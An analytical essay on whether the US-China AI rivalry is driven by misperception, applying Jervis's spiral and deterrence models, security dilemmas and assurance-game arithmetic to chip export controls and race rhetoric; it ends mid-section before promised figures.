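# Misperception, spiral dynamics and threat inflation in the US-China AI rivalry

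## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the two leading producers of artificial intelligence, and for several years politicians, officials and company heads, most of them American, have described the two countries as being in a race. They usually describe the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in almost every field. Some writers think that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other states. Others doubt that such a lead would last, and some doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence at all.

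The claim examined here is that the US and Chinese governments each push AI forward faster and less cautiously than they otherwise would because they misjudge what the other can do, what the other wants, or what the contest is worth. On this view, any race between them results from these errors, and both would choose restraint if they judged correctly.

The idea has a Cold War precedent. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite to suggest that the nuclear arms race was a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides had different beliefs about what each stood to gain and neither side's beliefs matched the real payoffs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a similar view of AI. They see little public evidence that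 China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to try if the American story of a race gains acceptance.

The claim is right only if the beliefs are false and true beliefs would lead to restraint. The first condition can hold without the second. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, thought that Britain and France badly misread Hitler and would have gone to war much earlier if they had read him correctly.

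People who think the Chinese threat is real reject both halves and regard American fear as accurate. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence partly by pointing to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose roadmap towards superintelligence came with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this as typical of the case against pausing, which holds that China would gain an enormous advantage if America stopped alone.

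### The rivalry in outline

- **July 2017:** China's State Council published an AI development plan. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* describes its goal as becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.
- **November 2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project to acquire AGI.
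- **January 2025:** The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model more cost-effective than similar American ones, and upset stock markets worldwide.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3. It ranked third in the world shortly afterwards, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).
- **September 2026:** The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
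- **November 2026:** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The export controls target compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) treats AI as a product of algorithms, data and computing power. Of the three, computing power is the one that depends on physical goods a customs officer can stop. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

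American officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If the accusation is true, Chinese strength is harder to estimate, because a laboratory that relies on a rival's outputs might stay close behind that rival but struggle to overtake it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can test such a model, so its release reduces guesswork about its developer, although it doesn't show what the developer has kept back.

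### Four different mistakes

People who say that Washington or Beijing "misperceives" the other may be making several different claims, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the others.

The simplest kind of misperception is a mistake about capability. Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley in July 2026 by performing close to the best American models, so many informed people had evidently underestimated Chinese capability. By mid-September newer models had pushed it down to ninth place, and anyone who had concluded in July that China had caught up permanently had probably overcorrected. Such mistakes are easy to make with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles, and the tests used instead are imprecise.

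A government can also misread a rival's intentions while judging its capabilities correctly. An example in AI is the belief that China's leaders are determined to reach superintelligence first and use it to gain lasting dominance. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of that story. If he is right, Americans who believe it are wrong about what China wants, even if they have measured its models accurately. Jervis adds that when a rival does something unwelcome, decision-makers tend to think they have misread its motives, when they may have misread the situation it faced. China's drive to make its own advanced chips could reflect ambition, but it could equally be what any state would do after losing its suppliers.

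A state can also misjudge what its rival believes about it, and this mistake is harder to notice. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political system. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, as examples of how AI could make software flaws easier to turn into weapons. An American official who assumes that Beijing sees those models only as commercial products is making this mistake. Jervis thought that leaders with peaceful intentions commonly assume everybody can see those intentions. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Chinese border in Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson held that China would not intervene because it understood that the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders took the attack as proof of unremitting hostility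 because they had misjudged how China saw them.

The last mistake is to misjudge what winning is worth, which is an error about the world more than about the rival. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing in May 2025 that America "has to beat China in the AI race", a remark that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records as part of a bipartisan pattern. Neither statement specifies the prize. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. If they are right, a government racing for permanent dominance is pursuing something it cannot have, but if they are wrong, governments that treat AI as an ordinary industry are the ones making the mistake. Jervis's parallel is Vietnam, where the United States fought mainly to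 prevent the wave of Communist gains and the loss of American credibility that it expected to follow defeat. In his judgement, neither materialised.

Any of these mistakes can occur without the others, and each can go in either direction. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) links different misjudgements to different routes into conflict, including overconfidence, arms races and failure to prepare. Underrating a rival can therefore lead to a race, just as overrating it can. A government that thinks its rival is weak may decide that one short, intense effort will win the race.

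### When beliefs decide the outcome

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Meserole describes the usual sequence: a government unsure of its rival's plans builds up its forces as a precaution, the rival mistakes the precaution for aggression, and it builds up its own forces in turn. The spiral model is the account of how two states that want only security arm against each other in this way. Meserole argues that AI adds uncertainty because nobody knows exactly how armed forces will use it or how powerful it will become.

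A security dilemma can begin without either side being mistaken. A government that cannot tell what its rival intends may be right to be unsure and to take precautions. Few analysts would dispute that the United States and China are in a security dilemma, but this alone does not show that either has misjudged the other.

Whether misjudgement would matter depends on what each side wants, as two simple games illustrate. In both games, two governments each choose to race or hold back, and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

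In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Racing wins the prize if the rival holds back and avoids defeat if the rival races. A government in this position would race even if it had proof that the rival was peaceful, so a better estimate of the rival's intentions would not change its choice.

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, including winning alone, but will race if it expects the other to race. Two governments with these preferences will stop if they trust each other and race if they don't, and once they race, each takes the other's conduct as proof that it was right to worry. If being the only one to stop would be ruinous, even a fairly modest suspicion is enough to make a government race.

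*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among artificial agents, distinguishes the two games by motive. Players in the stag hunt defect out of fear, while players in the prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. Better information about a rival can remove fear, so misperception matters much more in the stag hunt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that the prospect of retaliation and reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. Beliefs about the other side then regain much of their importance.

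Researchers disagree about which game the two governments are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls the contest for superintelligence a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches the same structure after considering the dangers of a race and the benefits of cooperation. It ranks the outcomes for each side, from best to worst, as nobody racing, racing alone, both racing, and holding back while the other races. The model by Roussel and colleagues includes both a "Trust" world, which is an assurance game, and a "Preemption" world, in which a race is the only stable result. Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. This complicates the claim under examination, because an accurate report that China had almost caught up could then strengthen the case for racing.

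Roussel and colleagues also observe that states act on perceived rather than actual payoffs. A government that mistakenly expects victory to bring lasting dominance, and underestimates the danger of losing control of the technology, may treat a real assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma. It would then race even against a rival it trusted completely, so correcting its view of China would not stop it from racing.

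### Why hindsight is a poor judge

Jervis explains why waiting to see who turns out to be right is a poor way to settle the matter. One can judge a perception by its outcome, meaning whether it later proved true, or by its process, meaning how reasonable the inference was given the information available at the time, and the two tests often give different results. His example is Robert Vansittart, the senior British Foreign Office official who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could and overturn the existing order. Vansittart was correct, but Jervis doubts that he had reasoned better, or from more evidence, than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

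Estimates also involve probabilities, whether or not they are stated. If an analyst in early 2025 had given a Chinese laboratory a one-in-ten chance of producing the world's third-ranked model by the summer of 2026, the arrival of Kimi K3 would not show that the analyst was wrong, because one-in-ten events do happen. Judging the analyst's accuracy would take a long run of similar forecasts. Estimates of intentions are even harder to check. Jervis thinks intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards with every record open, and historians still argue about what Germany wanted before 1914.

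Forecasts in AI policy are also difficult to assess because they can change the outcomes they predict. If a warning of Chinese superiority leads to export controls that work, the warning will later look mistaken. If Rendall and colleagues are right that talk of a race could push China into one, a false belief about Chinese aims may later look correct.

Threat inflation, by contrast, means public claims that make a danger look greater than the available evidence warrants, whether or not the speaker believes them. Thrall and Cramer, who edited a book on the subject, set the standard at what "disinterested analysis would justify". Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses the term more narrowly, for knowing exaggeration, and uses "threat emphasis" when the speaker sincerely thinks the danger is massive. Rosenberg acknowledges that outsiders can hardly tell the two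 apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. The wider definition avoids that problem because it only requires comparing a claim with the evidence available at the time. It also fits how people often exaggerate. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* points out that a speaker can inflate a threat without lying, by describing a frightening possibility and leaving out how improbable it is.

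An honest analyst can therefore be wrong without inflating a threat. A speaker who does inflate one may still turn out to be right by luck. For example, someone who announced in 2023, with no basis, that Chinese models were about to match American ones was mishandling the evidence, even though the gap was narrow by 2026.

Motive still matters for finding a remedy, since better intelligence helps people who are mistaken but does little to change those who exaggerate on purpose. The Cato Institute's chapter argues that scholars diagnose misperception too readily, partly because dishonesty is hidden and partly because advice to see more clearly offends no important interest. Documents occasionally reveal deliberate exaggeration, as when Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, told his staff during the Iraq War to "keep elevating the threat". But the same chapter concedes that prudent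 warning is hard to separate from inflation when warning is the speaker's job. Rosenberg notes that officials often suffer more for understating a danger than for overstating it, which could lead even sincere officials to overestimate threats.

On AI, there is some evidence that officials are sincere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces an account by journalists who spoke on background with President Joe Biden's senior team. The journalists wrote that officials were far blunter than in public, and that they had other worries about AI but calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. That looks more like conviction than salesmanship, although officials may also be trying to persuade journalists when they speak on background.

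## The spiral model and the deterrence model

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that groups with no common authority over them have to guard against attack, so they gather power and alarm one another even if none of them wants conquest. At about the same time, the historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar process, which he called "Hobbesian fear". Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, quotes Butterfield's explanation that people feel their own fear vividly but cannot enter into the other side's fear, because they know that they themselves mean no harm.

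In Herz's account, states can see each other clearly and still end up arming, whereas in Butterfield's they suffer from a failure of imagination. Robert Jervis combined the two ideas in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model. Two years later he asked when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild.

### One turn of the spiral

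Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes an example from the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In simplified form, one turn of the spiral goes like this:

1. Britain keeps a navy large enough to protect its shipping.
2. Germany cannot be sure what that navy is for, but it can see that the same ships could seize its colonies and stop its trade.
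3. Germany builds a powerful fleet of its own.
4. Britain knows that it had no plan to attack and assumes that Germany knows this too. It sees no defensive reason for the German fleet, so it concludes that Germany is hostile.
5. Britain builds more ships, and Germany has more to fear than it had at the start.

Jervis accepts that Germany's navy was directed against Britain, and he calls the British view of it "half correct". The British overlooked how far their own fleet already threatened Germany.

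Nobody in this sequence has to be mistaken before the fourth step. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, therefore separates spirals that are tragedies from those that are blunders. In a tragedy, a state knows that its arms will frighten others and provoke a response, but it has no other way to be safe. A blunder can come from the false belief that threats make other states give in, or from failing to see what a rival needs to be secure. Van Evera would reserve the name "spiral model" for blunders. Better information can stop a blunder but does little about a tragedy, so only blunders support the claim that the United States and China are racing by mistake.

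The chip controls of October 2022 show how the fourth step could arise in AI. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), contrasts two descriptions of them. American officials said the controls were aimed at China's armed forces and not meant to hold back its economy. A semiconductor expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. If the officials were sincere and assumed that Beijing believed them, they would have had trouble seeing a hostile Chinese response as defensive.

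### Why the mistake is easy to make

Jervis traces the mistake to ordinary habits of judgement. Governments blame a rival's unwelcome acts on its character and aims, but excuse their own as forced by circumstances. An MIT teaching handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, adds that governments also expect the rival to know they had no choice. They then mistake its anger for a bluff and increase the pressure to call it. In 1907 Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the British Foreign Office, tried to correct this habit among his colleagues. He wrote that the empire must look to a foreign reader of the British press like a giant sprawled over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach "without eliciting a scream". Jervis notes that few of his colleagues could believe others saw Britain that way.

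Governments also assume that their peaceful intentions are obvious, as Acheson did over Korea in 1950. He had been just as confident a year earlier, at a Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Senator Tom Connally asked him whether only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Acheson agreed and cited the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of aggressive intent. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, concluded that the United States should build up its arms whenever it was unsure of Soviet aims, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, it would lose only money. His argument leaves out how a peaceful but frightened Soviet Union would respond, which Jervis considers usually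 the greater loss.

A third habit is to see a plan behind uncoordinated acts. Foreigners see what a government does but rarely the quarrels, confusion and disobedience behind it, so they assume the government is more unified than it is. In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed the other's agents were following orders and became more suspicious. Americans who interpret every release by a Chinese AI company as a move by the Chinese government may be making the same mistake, although the inference is more reasonable than it was in Samoa because the Chinese state has real power over business.

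Finally, people fit new evidence to what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected Germany to try to break through the British blockade and took the movement for that, so the invasion surprised them. Jervis thinks this habit can be reasonable, because nobody could think while revising every belief after every report, and governments have to allow for deception. He points out that Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing view just as Chamberlain did. An analyst who believes that China is aggressive can therefore discount a friendly Chinese gesture without reasoning badly, and so can be wrong for a long time.

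Jervis concluded that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. He based this on his reading of many cases, but later admitted that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations, which makes any such count unreliable. He also saw that a government might know about the bias and sensibly leave it uncorrected. An unnecessary arms race is harmful, but trusting an aggressor may be so much worse that even a small chance of doing so outweighs a large chance of an unnecessary race.

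### When restraint invites attack

In the deterrence model, the rival is an expansionist state, meaning one that would exploit another's restraint even if its own security were assured. Restraint therefore invites it to go further. In the spiral model, both sides are security seekers, meaning states that would accept mutual restraint if they were confident the other side would keep to it.

The deterrence model also involves mistakes, but different ones. A government makes a concession, hoping to satisfy its rival. The rival knows its aims are much larger, assumes the government knows this too, and takes the concession as a sign of fear, so it demands more. When the government finally refuses and threatens war, the rival does not believe the threat and goes too far. The usual example is Munich in 1938, where Chamberlain agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

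The two models give opposite advice. If the spiral model fits, a government should reassure its rival, meet its reasonable grievances and avoid threats, because threats will frighten it into arming. If the deterrence model fits, the government should stand firm early and make its threats believable, because concessions will embolden its rival. A government that knows about the spiral can still choose wrongly. British leaders in the 1930s thought that misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. Jervis, a leading theorist of the spiral model, wrote that this policy "helped destroy Europe".

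The MIT handout lists conditions that favour firmness, including one that clearly applies to AI. Concessions are more dangerous when the thing conceded adds to the rival's power to take more, since "its ability to eat will grow with the eating". Advanced chips fit that description because a country that obtains them can train better models, use those models to speed up its research, and face its rival from a stronger position the following year. An American could favour export controls for this reason without thinking China unusually wicked.

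In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply the deterrence model fully to China. They argue that Beijing wants a different world order and is planning to invade Taiwan. They expect China to sign an AI agreement and then cheat, as Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, while American courts would make American companies comply. They add that China trails the United States in the best models and the hardware to run them, so a slowdown that only the United States observed would help China catch up. If they are right, a more accurate view of China would lead Washington to compete harder.

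The evidence cited for Chinese cheating comes largely from China's record on trade agreements and from historical parallels. It is a good reason not to rely on Chinese promises, but it is weaker evidence of Chinese aims, because a frightened state that expected the other side to cheat would also have a motive to cheat.

### Telling the two apart

Rising hostility is poor evidence for either model. Japan and the United States exchanged increasingly sharp threats during the 1930s, which looks like a spiral, but Jervis thinks the threats mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan was willing to risk defeat to keep dominating China, and the United States was willing to fight to stop it from doing so. Historians disagree in the same way about whether Britain and France stumbled into the Seven Years' War over a trivial quarrel or were competing for control of North America from the beginning.

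Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, treats a rival's response to restraint as a central question. A security-seeking state should answer real restraint with some of its own, though perhaps slowly, because it may at first suspect a trick. An expansionist state should accept the benefit and ask for more. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American journalist that Western concessions would only bring further demands, as the deterrence model predicts.

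The test is hard to run because governments seldom try restraint on anything important, so historians have to guess what would have happened if they had. An expansionist state that is temporarily weak may also reciprocate restraint while it catches up. Other evidence can help. Security seekers should pass up chances to expand when they don't need to for their own protection, and their private records should show fear of the other side and regret about the contest. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) recommends that policymakers say beforehand what evidence would count against their favoured explanation, which would at least make it harder for them to interpret everything as support for it.

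When Jervis applied such tests to the Cold War, he mostly concluded that it was not a security dilemma. Soviet leaders did not want to preserve the status quo, and American leaders did not believe it could last. He allowed that parts of the conflict might have been a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would have settled for safety but circumstances made it unattainable, so better diplomacy would not have helped much. But he made an exception for some of the weapons, because from the mid-1960s leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped to gain from superiority. There, he thought, greater empathy could have moved them towards their common interest. A real political conflict can therefore include an arms race sustained by fear. By the same logic, evidence that China and the United States want different things in Asia would not settle whether they need to race in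 AI.

### Four worlds, and where AI belongs

In Jervis's 1978 account, the strength of the security dilemma depends on two features of military technology: whether attacking is easier than defending, and how easily an observer can tell defensive or civilian uses from offensive or military ones (distinguishability). Together, these features give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
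|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: a state can protect itself only by threatening others, and arms races are likely | A security dilemma exists, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's choice of weapons gives warning | Doubly stable |

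Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, and that for most of history defence had the advantage but offensive and defensive forces looked alike. His nuclear example shows how much telling offensive from defensive weapons can matter. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so each side has to worry about how many the other builds. In 1978, submarine-launched missiles could hit cities but were little use against other submarines. If both sides relied on them, either could build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

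AI clearly belongs in the top row. Dodge and Hochberg, in a section they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote, point out that one model can help a lawyer and a fraudster on the same day without any change an inspector could see. The same is true of a model that finds software flaws, since a list of flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them.

Which column AI belongs in is less certain. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help a state find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile shield without gaps. Jervis explains that nuclear strategists count even such a shield as offensive because a state that can protect its own cities can threaten others without fear of retaliation. If James Fearon is right about countermeasures, AI belongs in the right-hand column, where governments can safely wait to see what a rival does.

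Governments act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage. Before 1914, European leaders thought that attack had a great advantage, but trench warfare showed that it did not. If today's leaders wrongly believe that the first state to reach superintelligence will be able to disarm the others, they could bring on the arms race of the doubly dangerous case even though their actual situation is safer.

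### Kot's account of American fears

Kot argues that the distinguishability of a dual-use technology depends partly on the country that has it, whereas much writing on the subject treats it as a property of the technology. He looks at how far a state can direct private companies and how closely its civilian and military industries are joined. Where both links are strong, knowing that a chip went to a private firm does little to reassure a foreign government, because the state could pass the chip on to the army.

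Kot uses this idea to explain American export policy since the 1990s. At that time, Washington approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. This worked only as long as officials could tell civilian purposes from military ones. China had moved from Mao's planned economy towards a form of capitalism in which the state still steers private capital to its own ends, and Xi Jinping's policies then drew civilian and military industry closer together. American officials came to believe that more and more Chinese companies had links to the People's Liberation Army. They gradually stopped judging each buyer separately and restricted whole classes of technology for the entire country.

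If this is correct, much American suspicion is a reasonable response to real uncertainty, and some of China's own policies added to that uncertainty. American officials may still have misjudged the danger. Being unable to rule out military use is different from knowing it is likely, and a blanket ban treats the two alike. Jervis's finding that governments exaggerate a rival's unity also applies here. The Chinese state may have more control over its companies than Western states have over theirs, but much less than American officials believe.

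It is also unclear whether American officials found Chinese companies harder to trust because the companies changed, or because the officials had already decided that China was a threat and were therefore inclined to see military links. Kot's thesis proposes controlling for threat perception to separate the two explanations. Kot also cautions that he studied only one case, and that the contrast between a free-market America and a state-capitalist China is too simple. A Chinese official who put Kot's two questions to American AI companies that work for the Pentagon might also find those companies hard to trust.

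### Can security seekers recognise each other?

Some scholars doubt that the spiral model explains much. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller asked why states would feel threatened if all of them wanted only security. He answered that some states are predators, and that theorists of the security dilemma had left them out. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer accepts that fear drives great powers, but argues that they can never be sure of each other's intentions, now or later, so the safe course is to gain as much power as possible. In his view, hardly any great power is content with what it has. By this logic, correcting American beliefs about China's present leaders would change little, because Washington would still have to prepare for their successors.

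Jervis answered Schweller that predatory states do not have to be present. It is enough that a government cannot rule them out, and no government can bind its successors. But this answer partly concedes Mearsheimer's position, because if uncertainty about the future is enough to cause a race, present misperception may not be needed.

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd think Mearsheimer is too pessimistic. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Glaser argued that building up power is risky because it provokes rivals and leads them to suspect that the state is greedy. Even a government that cares only about its own safety may therefore do better to choose defensive forces or accept limits on arms. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), Kydd argued that security seekers can identify themselves by costly signals, which are acts that a security seeker would perform but that an expansionist state would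 lose too much by faking. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that he would withdraw troops and tanks from Eastern Europe is a familiar example, since a leader who hoped to invade the West would have needed them.

If security seekers can usually reveal themselves, as Kydd argues, then a rivalry that lasts for decades suggests that at least one side isn't a security seeker, which is close to Schweller's position. Kydd also thought that states reveal their motives by how they treat weaker neighbours and minorities at home. Americans who distrust Beijing can cite its pressure on Taiwan and its repression in Xinjiang as evidence that doesn't depend on any guess about AI.

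The absence of a reassuring signal is weak evidence of hostile intent when a state has few opportunities to send one, as is the case with AI. When offensive and defensive forces look alike, a government has trouble finding something to give up that only an aggressor would want. Dodge and Hochberg argue convincingly that proposals for joint limits are a weak signal from the country that is behind, because an expansionist state in that position would make them too. The leader would give up more through the same restraint, so its offer would reveal more, but it also has more to lose if it has misjudged its rival. Open-weight releases are just as ambiguous. A sympathetic observer may see a Chinese company sharing its work, while Dodge and Hochberg see an attempt to damage the business of its American competitors.

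Trade used to supply some of the missing information. Meserole warned in 2018 that strict export controls on both sides would leave each country less certain of what the other could do, because markets reveal capabilities. Jervis suggested inspection and dividing a large bargain into small exchanges, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. In AI, small exchanges look easier to arrange than inspection, provided that a single act of cheating cannot produce a decisive lead.

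## How a mistaken belief can start a race

In an assurance game, a government wants to hold back but will do so only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Some illustrative numbers show how confident it has to be. Suppose each government values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 3 | 2 |

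Let *p* be the probability the government assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, because it brings 4 if the rival restrains and nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

A government that sees only a 60% chance that its rival will hold back will race, even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Restraint is the better choice only if that chance is above 2/3, because restraining against a rival that races loses two points, while racing against a rival that would have restrained loses one. If restraining alone were worth −6 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 8/9.

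Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, derive the general rule. Some rivals in their model always race, and mutual restraint is possible only if the chance of facing one is below a cutoff. With the payoffs above, the cutoff is 1/3, which is the same condition stated the other way round. They also show that even when mistrust is low, mutual racing remains an equilibrium if both sides choose at the same time, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone. Two governments that are nearly certain of each other's good intentions can therefore still race because each expects the other to.

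### Reading too much into a rival's race

Now suppose the rival has already started racing, and two advisers to the same government, Adams and Baker, must judge what this reveals. Both initially thought there was a 20% chance that the rival was expansionist, and both assume expansionist states always race. They disagree only about how often a security seeker races out of fear. Adams thinks this happens 10% of the time, and Baker thinks 60%. Suppose Baker is right.

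Imagine 100 rivals of this kind. Twenty are expansionist, and all twenty race. Adams expects 8 of the 80 security seekers to race as well, so he expects 28 racers in all. Twenty of those 28 are expansionist, and he concludes that the chance of facing an expansionist is 71%. Baker expects 48 of the 80 security seekers to race, which makes 68 racers, and he arrives at 29%. Both have applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

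probability of an expansionist, given a race = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*r*)

Here *r* is the rate at which security seekers race.

The example assumes that the government can reassure a security seeker, who will then show restraint, and that an expansionist will race regardless. Adams puts the chance that the rival will show restraint at 29%, far below the 2/3 needed to justify restraint, and recommends racing. Baker puts it at 71%, just above the threshold, and recommends restraint. The advisers share the same evidence, starting estimate and payoffs. They disagree only because Adams underestimates how often a peaceful rival races out of fear, the mistake Jervis expected from leaders who think their own good intentions are obvious.

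If the government follows Adams's advice and the rival was in fact a security seeker, the rival now sees a race too. An adviser on the other side who reasons as Adams did will also reach 71%, and both governments will keep racing.

Understanding a rival's fear is not enough to stop a race, because something also has to relieve that fear before the next move. Baker's advice in the example depends heavily on how often this happens. If nothing reassures the frightened security seeker, it will go on racing 60% of the time. Baker would then put the chance of restraint at only 28% and would have to recommend racing. Even reassurance that usually works may not be enough, because he needs it to succeed about 94% of the time to recommend restraint.

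The starting estimate matters just as much. If both advisers had begun at 25% instead of 20%, Baker would have ended at 36% and recommended racing. Someone who thinks China's conduct justifies a starting estimate of 50% can share Baker's beliefs about fear and still put the chance that China is expansionist at 63%. Given these payoffs, that person has a sound case for racing, and disagrees with Baker more about China's record than about psychology.

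The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose security seekers really race only 10% of the time, but an adviser puts the figure at 90%. When the rival races, the adviser estimates a 22% chance that it is expansionist, instead of the correct 71%, and recommends restraint. If the government follows this advice, it will probably mistake ambition for fear, in the deterrence model's terms, and get the worst outcome in the table.

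Even Baker, who makes no mistake, raises his suspicion from 20% to 29% when he sees the rival race. Andrew Kydd proved more generally in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that an arms build-up can make a rival more fearful without any psychological bias. The misperception in the example is therefore only the gap between 29% and 71%. Measuring such a gap requires knowing how often frightened states race.

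### Restraint that the other side misses

Adams saw the rival's action correctly but misjudged the reason for it. A government may also misread the action itself and think that a rival that has held back is racing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse this case with the same formula, using *r* for the chance that observers mistake restraint for hostility.

In the model, letting the governments move in turn can make restraint easier. With the payoffs above and a 10% chance of misreading, the side that moves first does better to show restraint as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is expansionist is below 44%, compared with 33% when both move at once. This works because the rival usually sees the first mover's restraint, and a security seeker that sees it will show restraint too. Once the chance of misreading rises above 25%, moving in turn makes restraint harder.

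Over many rounds, the outcome depends on whether a government knows that its rival has misread it. If misreadings are public, two peaceful governments eventually learn that neither is hostile, and both hold back. If misreadings are private, a government that held back and then sees its rival race cannot tell whether the rival is hostile or mistakenly believes it is responding to a hostile act. Two peaceful governments can then become stuck in permanent conflict, even if misreadings are rare. The result assumes that governments care only about the immediate round, so it probably understates the chance that a patient government would risk a peaceful move to learn whether its rival is hostile. It still qualifies Kydd's earlier conclusion that spirals between security seekers should make up only a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves.

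House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan is a real example of two sides disagreeing about who moved first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that most Americans saw the visit as consistent with the existing arrangement, while China saw it as a major escalation. Restraint in AI is probably even easier to miss than restraint over Taiwan, because a decision not to train a model leaves very little for a foreign government to see.

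### Misjudging a rival's strength

A government can also get its rival's intentions right and its strength wrong. Economists often describe races for an innovation as contests in which effort raises the chance of winning but does not ensure it. Suppose two governments compete for a prize worth *V*, and their strengths are *a* and *b*. Each side's chance of winning is its strength multiplied by its effort, divided by the total of that product for both sides. Each unit of effort costs one unit of value. A government will add effort until the last unit brings in no more than it costs, and when both do so, each spends

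*V* · *ab* / (*a* + *b*)²

With a prize of 100 and equal strengths, each side spends 25. If one side is four times as strong as the other, each spends 16. The leader can spend less because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard spends less because more effort would improve its chances only a little.

A leader that mistakes a distant rival for an equal will therefore work too hard. The effect on the race as a whole depends on who else shares the mistake. The figures below assume the true ratio is 4:1, and that anyone who wrongly believes the two sides are equal thinks the other side believes this too.

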